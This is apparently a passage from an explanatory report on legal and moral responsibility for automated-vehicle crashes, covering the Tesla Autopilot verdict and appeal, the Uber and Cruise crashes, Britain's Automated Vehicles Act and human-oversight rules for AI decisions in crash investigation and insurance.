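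Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care in making it. The claims that went to trial were defective design and failure to warn, according to Midpage's case summary (2025). Bloom had already dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. The jury could therefore make Tesla pay compensation without finding that its engineers were careless. One issue was whether an ordinary consumer would expect Autopilot to avoid the side of a vehicle parked outside its lane at night.

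Tesla argued that McGee was the sole legal cause of the crash. But a crash can have several causes, and one party's fault doesn't cancel another's, especially when the second party could foresee the first one's mistake. A manufacturer has a duty to design for drivers who sometimes fail to watch the road, even though watching it is the driver's duty. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that blaming the driver had worked for Tesla in an earlier trial over a fatal crash, in which the driver had been drinking and was also a plaintiff. In McGee's crash, Benavides Leon and Angulo had never agreed to supervise the car.

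The plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore criticised the design on three grounds, and Tesla had a serious answer to each:

| Criticism | Evidence for the plaintiffs | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot didn't monitor the driver well enough | 23 strikeouts, after which McGee could soon resume | Drivers without Autopilot are distracted by phones too |
| It worked on roads it wasn't meant for | The manual's warning and the county road | The driver decides where to use driver assistance, and a block wouldn't have stopped him accelerating |
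| It should have warned him or braked | The car had detected the Tahoe | No 2019 car could reliably do this at that speed, at night, for a vehicle side-on |

Tesla's expert tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo to support the last answer. Bloom allowed his night-time tests but excluded the daytime ones, in which the cars approached a target from behind at 25 mph, because they bore little resemblance to the crash.

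The monitoring criticism seems the strongest, because it doesn't depend on what emergency braking could do in 2019. Tesla had a record of McGee repeatedly failing to supervise Autopilot, and he could undo its remedy in moments. Causation is the weak point, because the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. But a driver who has to steer has more reason to look up, so the jury could reasonably find that Autopilot made a difference.

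### Checking the $243 million

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone:

$129,000,000 × 0.33 = $42,570,000

$42,570,000 + $200,000,000 = $242,570,000

The total matches the award reported in *Benavides v. Tesla* on the website CarComplaints. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* divides the compensation into $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which add up to the same $42.6 million after rounding.

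Comparative fault usually reduces a claimant's award because of her own mistakes, but here it divided liability between two wrongdoers, Tesla and McGee. Tesla doesn't pay McGee's 67% share, and he had settled with the plaintiffs separately, according to Fortune (2025).

The punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the total. Under strict liability, compensation for a defective product does not depend on the manufacturer's fault, but Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. To decide on them, jurors therefore had to consider what Tesla knew about inattentive drivers and how it promoted Autopilot.

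The 33% measures Tesla's share of responsibility for the harm, not how badly it behaved, so it doesn't show how they answered. A company that made an honest design mistake could bear a larger share than one that acted outrageously.

### Where the appeal stands

Tesla asked for a new trial, a judgment in its favour or a smaller award. It argued, among other things, that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury (Electrek, 2026). Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

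The case is now before the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Several of Tesla's supporters, including Florida, Alabama, Georgia and a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), filed briefs on 9 July 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, makes the fullest argument against the punitive award. It contends that a manufacturer should not be punished if it met industry standards, took steps to reduce misuse and was not mainly at fault. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 Florida appeal decision that rejected punitive damages over Autopilot on facts the foundation calls materially similar. That decision is a real obstacle for the plaintiffs. The argument about McGee's larger share of the fault is weaker, since his carelessness reveals little about how Tesla behaved. Meeting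 industry standards is evidence of care, but in 2017 the NTSB had already recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit systems like Autopilot to suitable roads and monitor drivers better.

The dispute over the amount is partly about what to multiply. The three states want to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's own share of the compensation. Measured against the full $129 million, the $200 million would already be well within three times. The possible results, leaving aside a new trial, are:

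| Result on appeal | Punitive damages | Tesla owes in total |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share, the foundation's fallback | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| Liability stands, no punitive damages | None | $42.6 million |
| Judgment for Tesla | None | Nothing |

Before the trial, Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. It will pay less than that only if the court removes nearly all the punitive damages or overturns the finding of liability.

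### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When a complex automated system fails, the nearest person may take the blame despite having had limited control over its behaviour, which protects the reputation of the system and the organisation behind it. This may have happened to Vasquez. Elish's main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, after which public accounts concentrated on operators' mistakes and paid less attention to the automation they were working with.

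Tempe fits this in several ways. Uber's engineers and managers, not Vasquez, chose to discard Herzberg's tracking history, delay the braking, disable the Volvo's safety features and remove the second operator. None of them faced charges. The company also gave Vasquez a task that people do badly. The NTSB cites decades of research on automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system too little because it seldom fails. Monitoring tends to get worse as the system becomes more reliable.

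Vasquez had accepted a real duty. Uber paid her to watch the road, gave her three weeks of training and banned phones. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. An attentive operator would probably have had enough time to prevent Herzberg's death or at least slow the car. Someone whose whole job is to step in is still responsible when the machine fails.

This reply rebuts the claim that Vasquez was a mere scapegoat, but it doesn't show that she alone deserved to answer for the crash. She could control whether she streamed a show on her phone, but staying alert for hours while almost nothing happens is much harder to control. If she had been facing the road with her mind elsewhere and had reacted a second too late, prosecuting her would have seemed far less fair, although Uber's part in the crash would have been the same.

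McGee fits Elish's description less well. He was speeding, had ignored many warnings and had more control than anyone else in the last few seconds. The civil jury also found the manufacturer liable. This suggests that whether a driver becomes a crumple zone depends partly on the legal process. Prosecutors tend to look for an individual with a guilty state of mind, and it is often easier to prove what a driver did in the last six seconds than what a company neglected over two years. In a product liability case, a jury can examine what the company did over those years.

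### Is anyone responsible for what a machine learns?

Elish worries that blame lands on the wrong person. The philosopher Andreas Matthias worried that it might have nowhere fair to land. His argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that learns from experience can change how it behaves after its makers have finished with it.
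3. Its makers and operators may then be unable, even in principle, to predict or control some of what it does.
4. So nobody can fairly be held responsible for those actions, although people still feel that someone should be.

Someone can be responsible for a harm even if nobody could have predicted the specific action that caused it. People at Uber could predict that the software would sometimes misclassify people, since it was a prototype, even though they could not have predicted that it would classify Herzberg as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Ordinary design decisions about tracking, braking and backup made the errors deadly. Engineers could have changed every one of those decisions before the crash, and they did so afterward. In Uber's simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

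Some replies to Matthias rely on shared responsibility. Sven Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) treats an automated car as one participant in a collaboration that people start, supervise and can stop or redesign. Even if no single person controls the whole outcome, each can answer for part of it. The 67/33 verdict is a rough legal version of this idea. The weakness of this approach is that responsibility can be spread so thinly across a company that no individual feels any of it, and a $43 million payment by a large corporation may not change that.

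Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a stricter test with two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people it serves and affects, a condition they call tracking. Its behaviour must also be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

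Uber's system fails the tracking condition badly, because a person in the road is an overwhelming reason to brake and the software was designed to wait. Tracing is harder to assess. Vasquez knew she was responsible for intervening, but it isn't clear that she knew the software would delay braking for a second without alerting her. The engineers understood the software, but the company had no safety division to consider how the software's limits would combine with the operator's. Putting a human at the wheel was therefore not enough for meaningful control, even though a human could have prevented the crash.

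Strict liability offers a practical way around part of the gap by letting an injured person recover money without proving that anyone could have predicted the machine's behaviour. If a learned behaviour were unforeseeable and the company had taken every sensible precaution, a court could still order it to pay compensation for a defect, but punishing it would be unjust. The Washington Legal Foundation is right about that principle, though Tesla's handling of Autopilot is a doubtful example.

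### How people divide blame in experiments

Vasquez's conviction and the Key Largo verdict are only two cases, so experiments can help test whether people tend to blame the human. Awad, Levine and colleagues reported several in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020). Participants read short accounts of a car that had killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver who could override the main one, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame.

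The experiments varied who had made a mistake. In some accounts, the main driver was on a safe course until the backup wrongly took over and hit the pedestrian, so only the backup was at fault. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, so both were at fault.

In the study by Awad and colleagues, when only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The Tempe and Key Largo crashes resemble the second case. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient toward faulty automation, and that safety standards for these cars may need to come from national laws instead of verdicts.

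The Key Largo verdict provides some support for each side of that prediction. The jury assigned twice as much responsibility to the driver as to the manufacturer, but it also imposed $200 million in punitive damages, which does not look lenient. The jurors had much more to work with than the participants, including weeks of evidence, instructions on the law and the company's record. A short written account leaves out details such as the company's marketing and the 23 strikeouts. The jurors also saw people the car had injured, while the participants only read about a faulty car.

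A later paper, *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), asked people to judge mistakes by an automated car and by a human driver in situations of varying difficulty. People made some allowance for difficulty, but overall they blamed the automated car more than the human. Each account had only one driver, so this isn't a failed replication of the earlier work. People may judge a machine harshly when it is the only one they can blame, but still blame the human when one is also involved. If so, adding a human supervisor could reduce the blame on a manufacturer without making its car safer, which gives companies a poor reason to keep a person at the wheel.

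### Making supervision possible

After the crash, Uber made changes it could have made earlier. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a compulsory break after two. A camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber's own system no longer waited before braking. Uber also cut the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, which gave everyone more time to react.

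These measures make a lapse less likely without relying on the operator being a better person than Vasquez, and they give the car another chance to stop when a lapse happens. They also make individual blame fairer, because an operator who ignores a chime, a colleague and a rest schedule has much less excuse.

The same reasoning applies to people who review AI findings about crashes. An adjuster who approves a model's fault percentage may be the only person named in the file, and a driver who loses money because of a bad estimate will naturally blame that adjuster. But an employer that expected a decision every two minutes bears most of the responsibility.

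## Investigating driverless crashes in San Francisco and Britain

When a driverless car crashes, investigators can't ask a driver what happened. Most of the evidence is in the car's records, which its operator usually holds. After a 2023 crash in San Francisco, several regulators relied on the robotaxi company Cruise to show them its records, and at first they missed the worst part of the crash. Britain has passed a law that lets independent inspectors collect such evidence themselves, but most of the law isn't expected to take effect until 2027.

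### Nine seconds on Fifth Street

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman walked into a crosswalk near Market Street against the signal. A Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The Nissan's human driver fled. The robotaxi, which had nobody inside, ran over her, stopped, then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres).

The fullest public account is in two documents that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator: a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with officials, and a reconstruction by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise commissioned both, and Exponent worked from Cruise's data.

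| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second |
| +1.83 | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | It detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and begins an immediate stop |
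| +8.8 | It comes to rest |

The robotaxi correctly tracked both the Nissan and the woman until the Nissan hit her. It predicted that their paths would conflict, but its planning software didn't account for how a collision between them might affect the robotaxi's lane. After that first impact, the robotaxi tracked her only intermittently.

Two further errors caused the dragging. Just before the robotaxi hit her, only her raised leg was in view of the laser sensors that its collision detection relied on. The software placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact led the car to pull over in the outermost lane. Although it was already in that lane, its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so it moved off to find a place to stop.

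The robotaxi never recognised that a person was underneath it, although a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. It stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the system treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

### Was the second impact avoidable?

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. It also concluded that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first impact. This second conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. By its calculation, the car could have avoided her completely by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before contact, and the Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before contact:

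2.9 − 0.78 = 2.12 seconds

That is how long a driver or a computer had to react to the first impact. Exponent allows two to three seconds for a person to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the quickest drivers would have stopped in time. An automated system should need much less than two seconds, provided its designers have programmed it to brake when a pedestrian is hit in the next lane. Cruise redacted long passages from the public copy of the reconstruction to protect business information, so outsiders can't check how Exponent reached its more cautious view.

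The second movement is easier to judge, because Exponent found that an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

### What officials were shown

That night, the police let Cruise take the robotaxi back to its own premises rather than impounding it as evidence. In exchange, they got a copy of a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. In their report, the police found the Nissan's driver most at fault and cited the woman for a violation. Both findings may be right, but they concern only the first impact.

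At 3:45 a.m. Cruise's director of systems integrity, Matt Wood, told colleagues in an internal message that the car had moved again after the collision. At 6:28 a.m. staff received a 45-second video that included the dragging, and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's briefings. But senior managers were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the first impact. Staff planned to play the full video to officials and wait for questions.

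| Audience on 3 October | What Cruise told or showed them | When they received or watched the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video that froze or stopped early; nothing about the dragging | That afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol | A video whose length is disputed; nothing about the dragging | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services | A phone call that left out the dragging | 19 October |
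| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times | At the meeting |
| Reporters | A shorter video, and a false statement that the car had stopped immediately | Cruise did not show it to them |

The city officials noticed the second movement and asked about it, though Cruise's staff hadn't pointed it out. Two of the Cruise employees in that meeting were also watching the full video for the first time, and one described seeing the car move again as a "jolt of lightning".

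The DMV maintains that the video it was shown ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended remember playing the full version, although one agrees with the DMV. A forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably played or tried to play the full video, but considers the dispute irrelevant because Cruise should have explained what had happened. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency.

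An investigator who depends on evidence the operator selects can't check the operator. The DMV's officials could only ask about what they had seen, and they had no other record to compare it with. When they later requested nine camera views, Cruise first showed them six, leaving out the low front cameras, which showed the impact and the second movement most clearly. The claimants in the Key Largo case had a similar problem until their experts got into the Tesla's computers.

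### Penalties for the omission

Cruise also had to file written reports with NHTSA describing events before, during and after the crash. It left the first two largely to a paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging when he drafted the first. Cruise didn't mention the dragging until its third report, a month after the crash, following pressure from its majority owner, General Motors.

NHTSA found the omission by watching the video it had requested. In 2024 it imposed a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer oversight. The Utilities Commission settled for $112,500, and federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine, for a total of about $2.1 million across the three payments.

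Losing permission to operate probably hurt Cruise far more. The DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere, recalled 950 driving systems and cut 24% of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The official findings differ on whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence didn't establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and bad judgement. Ten months later, the company admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

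The admission deserves more weight because Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and the firm didn't interview any of the regulators. But the admission was part of a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back the charge for three years if the company meets its obligations. No court has therefore tested the evidence about what each person intended.

The software writer Luu, who published detailed notes on the report, argues that the conduct it condemns is normal for a technology company, and probably more open than the conduct of most. If so, regulators have even more reason not to rely on a company's own idea of adequate disclosure.

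### Who answers under Britain's Act

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out who is responsible when nobody is driving. It covers vehicles that the government has authorised as able to travel safely and legally without a person controlling them or watching the road ready to step in. Each one must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer. This company must keep the vehicle up to the required standard for as long as it is in use, have the money and competence to do so, and give the regulator safety information. Giving false safety information or withholding it can be a crime. The regulator can order changes, impose fines, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

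If the car has no responsible person inside, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey. The operator and the authorised entity can be the same company.

Some authorised cars will still have a person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the system is driving, that person doesn't commit an offence because of how the car drives. The immunity ends if the system asks the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. It also doesn't cover duties such as insuring the car. Rafaela Vasquez would not have had this protection in Tempe, because she was supervising a test car.

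A defendant who relies on the immunity in a criminal case must prove the facts that support it. This will often mean proving that the system was driving at the time, so a driver may need the company's records as much as the police do.

Compensation comes under an older law that is already in force, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 (Simmons & Simmons, *Liability to Licensing*, 2026). If an insured automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer must pay the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The injured person must still show that the vehicle caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove a software defect against a manufacturer.

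The 2024 Act also creates inspectors who, like the NTSB's, investigate to reduce risks and not to assign blame. This helps because an engineer may explain a mistake more fully to someone who isn't preparing a prosecution. Inspectors can enter premises, examine and remove evidence, and require people to provide information. Police and the regulator can still pursue the company separately.

These powers would have helped in San Francisco, but they wouldn't make inspectors fully independent of the company. Exponent read the robotaxi's data with Cruise's own visualisation software and met Cruise's engineers many times to understand it. An inspector who seizes a car's data will need software to read it and colleagues who can question the company engineers' explanations.

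### What is in force

Only the Act's general provisions took effect when it became law in May 2024. The government has been starting the rest in stages:

- **Passenger permits.** Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services began on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*. Permits can last up to five years, but the first pilot permits will last about 12 to 18 months.
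- **Detailed rules.** A consultation on authorisation, operator licensing, insurance and incident investigation closed on 5 March 2026, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport closes consultation on developing automated vehicles regulatory framework*.
- **Safety principles.** A consultation on ten draft principles closed on 9 September. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.
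- **Marketing.** Restrictions on how companies describe their vehicles take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

The law firm CMS expects full implementation, including authorisation, in the second half of 2027. Companies can already seek permits to carry passengers in pilot services, but the inspectors do not appear to have started work. If a pilot vehicle seriously injured someone before the inspectors started, police would probably have to investigate without them.

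### The San Francisco crash under British law

Suppose the same crash happened in London after the whole Act had taken effect, with Cruise as both the authorised entity and the licensed operator.

| Role | What would probably follow | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised entity (Cruise) | The regulator could demand the data, order a fix, and fine the company or suspend its authorisation | Whether one rare crash shows that the vehicle fell below the required standard |
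| Licensed operator (Cruise) | It would answer for how its remote staff responded | How quickly remote staff must step in |
| User-in-charge | Nobody, because the car was empty | Nothing on these facts |
| Robotaxi's insurer | It would pay the woman, then seek money from the Nissan's driver or Cruise | How much of her injury the robotaxi caused, and any reduction because she crossed against the signal |
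| Nissan's driver | Ordinary criminal and civil law would apply | Whether police could find the driver |
| Inspectors | They could take the car's data and publish lessons | Whether they would choose to investigate |

A driver who met the standard of being careful and competent might well have hit the woman, but would not have driven on with her under the car. A regulator that considered only the first impact, as Cruise's managers wanted the public to do, could conclude that the robotaxi had driven as well as a person.

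The insurance rule would help the woman most. Under the 2018 Act, an automated vehicle that partly caused a crash is treated as having caused it, and several causally connected crashes can count as a single crash. She would therefore have a strong claim against the robotaxi's insurer even though the Nissan hit her first and its driver disappeared. The insurer could still argue that it owed nothing for injuries from the first impact, and doctors might struggle to separate those from the rest.

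Her claim would also depend on evidence of the dragging. If her lawyers had only the 14-second video, the insurer might argue that the crash was bad luck and the robotaxi could not have stopped. Inspectors' powers to obtain the full record would reduce that risk, but only if she received their findings in time.

### Crash reports and traffic notices in the United States

US regulators still depend heavily on companies' own reports. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. An amended version, which took effect on 16 June 2025, kept the basic structure but significantly eased some duties, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies now have five days to file their first report of a serious crash, whereas Cruise had one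 day under the earlier version.

The longer deadline could improve the reports if companies use the time to examine their data. Cruise submitted its first report about eight hours after the full video reached staff, so it had the information but needed someone responsible for comparing the report with the video. In its May 2026 notice *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, the regulator, NHTSA, sought approval to collect the reports for three more years.

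NHTSA warns that companies have reported driver assistance systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. This mistake misstates who was supposed to be watching the road, so an investigator should confirm the type of system before using the reports to compare companies.

Since 1 July 2026, a California officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer can leave the notice in the car with its registration papers or give it to a company representative. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as a priority because the car's driving seemed dangerous.

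The Washington Times (2026) reported that the DMV investigates each notice and may restrict, suspend or revoke a permit if the company can't fix the problem. The memo doesn't provide for a fine. Acting against the permit suits software better than a small fine would, because one faulty rule can affect every car in a fleet. Cruise's history also suggests that companies have more to fear from losing a permit than from a small fine.

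Oddly, though, the company has to deliver the complaint about itself. Hiding a notice would be foolish, because a company that fails to deliver one risks its permit and the officer knows the notice exists. Sending a copy directly to the DMV would still be safer and cost almost nothing.

A notice would probably not have revealed the dragging in San Francisco. An officer who had only the 14-second video would have seen the Nissan commit an obvious violation and the robotaxi brake for a woman who had landed in front of it.

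### The recorder for automated driving

UN Regulation No. 157 requires cars with automated lane-keeping systems to record when the system was driving. Ordinary event data recorders don't have to record this. Automated lane-keeping systems drive on motorway-type roads while a person stays in the driver's seat, ready to take over on request. Britain applies UN vehicle regulations, but the United States isn't a party to the agreement behind them.

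Under the regulation, these cars must have a Data Storage System for Automated Driving. It keeps a log of events, each with a date and a time accurate to about a second:

- when the system switched on or off, and how
- when it asked the driver to take over, and why
- when it began an emergency manoeuvre or a manoeuvre to bring the car to a safe stop
- when it detected a collision or a serious failure

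The recorder must hold at least 2,500 entries, which should cover about six months of use, before it overwrites the oldest. Its contents must survive a serious impact, be protected against tampering and be readable through a standard connection. Under the regulation, who may read them depends on national law. China's draft crash rules, for example, would let police obtain such records. British insurers will need access too, because their duty to pay depends on whether the car was driving itself.

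The log leaves out most of what an investigator would need to explain a crash. It doesn't have to include video, the car's speed, the objects the system detected, or the reasons it chose one manoeuvre over another. The event data recorder stores speed if the crash triggers it, but the required speed record ends at the trigger, so neither the log nor the recorder would have to show how fast a car moved after hitting someone.

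This regulation didn't cover Cruise's robotaxi, but a similar log would have been useful. It would probably have shown a detected collision, followed by a manoeuvre to pull over. It couldn't have shown that a woman was under the car or that the software had registered a side impact. But DMV officials would have learned from it that the car had moved after the collision, which would have given them a reason to ask for the rest of the information.

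Explaining the crash would still have required the full sensor record. A regulator could require companies to preserve that record after any crash with an injury and to give investigators a complete copy, along with the software to read it, so that companies don't decide which camera footage investigators see. Companies should be able to do this quickly, since Cruise's system had the 45-second video ready less than five hours after the crash. The recordings would include bystanders and an injured woman, so the rule would need to limit who could watch them and how long they were kept.

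## Rules that require a human decision

Even a complete crash record has to be interpreted, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States increasingly want a person to do it. Most of their rules require that someone be able to step in, but few require any evidence that this person catches mistakes. Experiments suggest that reviewers often miss them.

### One crash file

Suppose a driver turns left across the path of an oncoming motorcyclist, who breaks a leg in the collision. The file that follows contains four pieces of AI work:

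1. Software drafts the police officer's narrative from a body-camera recording.
2. A language model picks the relevant record from the car's event data recorder, and an analyst uses it to estimate the car's speed.
3. The driver's insurer runs the dashcam video through a model, which gives the motorcyclist 30% of the fault.
4. The motorcyclist sues, and the insurer offers the model's output as evidence.

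The rules differ by place, so no real crash would fall under all of these:

| Rule | What it would mean for this file | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to understand, override and stop systems on the high-risk list | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | The insurer generally can't decide by machine alone | In force since 2018 |
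| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The insurer can decide more by machine alone but must offer human review | In force since February 2026 |
| California Penal Code section 13663 | The officer must disclose the AI draft, check it and sign the report | In force since January 2026 |
| US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 | The insurer would normally need an expert to show that the model is reliable | Proposal held back for further study |
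| Florida bill on claim denials | A qualified person would have to decide to deny the claim | Failed in 2025, refiled for the 2026 session |

### The EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority.

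These duties are sensible, but they describe only what the overseer could do. A police force could appoint a reviewer who has taken a course on automation bias and has full authority to overrule the software, but still approves nearly everything it produces. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch.

The list includes tools that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence when they investigate or prosecute crimes. If police were considering a criminal charge against the driver, software that chose between conflicting recorder data would probably qualify. The software that drafts the narrative is harder to classify, because it writes up evidence without obviously evaluating it, and the Act exempts some tools that perform only a preparatory task. Many European countries treat minor traffic offences as administrative matters, so tools used only for those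 may not qualify.

The list also covers tools that judges, or people acting on their behalf, use to interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a case. Some European courts appoint their own crash experts, and the list might also cover tools that those experts use.

Motor insurance is not on the high-risk list. The insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so a motor insurer could use a model to divide fault without meeting Article 14. The same model could be high-risk if a judge or an out-of-court insurance dispute body used it, because the entry on courts extends to alternative dispute resolution. This distinction is odd because most motor claims never reach a judge, so the insurer's division of fault may be the only one made.

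The EU has also delayed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026. The amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the deferred systems include those for law enforcement. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the high-risk list and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

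The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The first, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Developers therefore have little official guidance on how much oversight is enough.

### Decisions by machine alone

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to motor insurers. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Cutting an injured man's compensation by 30% very likely has such an effect. A separate EU directive has a similar rule for police work on crimes.

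Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An insurer can use the contract exception more readily for decisions about its own customer than about the motorcyclist, who has no contract with the other driver's insurer. German law partly fills this gap by letting insurers automate decisions that grant the claimant's request.

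An insurer might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an adjuster click "approve", so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, calculating a fault percentage could be an automated decision if adjusters nearly always accept the result. An insurer that built its own model might reply that the ruling doesn't apply to it, because SCHUFA was a separate company from the lender.

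Britain replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when this part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Companies can make most such decisions as long as they tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records. An insurer might therefore automate the 70/30 split in the motorcyclist's claim, but probably not the compensation for his broken leg, because that would rely on his health records.

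The word "meaningful" is an improvement if regulators check what reviewers do. But the new British rules rely more on the injured person to object, and most people don't object, as Western Australia's seatbelt fines showed.

US state rules requiring a human decision mostly apply to health insurance. Since 2025, for example, California has required a qualified health professional to decide whether treatment is medically necessary, whatever an algorithm recommends. Colorado extended its rules on unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms to car insurance in October 2025, but those rules cover how insurers govern their models and don't entitle claimants to a human decision.

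The Florida bill is broader. It would stop insurers from using AI as the sole basis for denying all or part of a claim, and would require a qualified person to make the decision. It may not cover reductions for comparative fault, because an insurer that pays the motorcyclist 70% might argue that it valued his claim and denied no part of it. It is hard to find a state law already in force that clearly requires a person to decide a motor claim. California's rule that a different employee must reconsider a finding of fault protects a customer's driving record and discount, not an injured person's compensation.

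### The officer's signature

The first document in the motorcyclist's file may influence everyone who reads it later. Products such as Draft One, from the body-camera company Axon, turn a recording into a narrative for the officer to edit. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) recounts that during a test in Heber City, Utah, the software picked up a Disney film playing in the background and wrote that the officer had turned into a frog. The article argues that errors that read well are more dangerous than absurd ones like this, which nobody will approve.

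California Highway Patrol officers have to keep the facts, each person's account and their own opinion separate in a crash report. A draft can mix these up in many places. If a driver says she thought the light was green and the draft reports that the light was green, it presents a disputed claim as a fact established by the officer, and that small change in wording could decide who pays.

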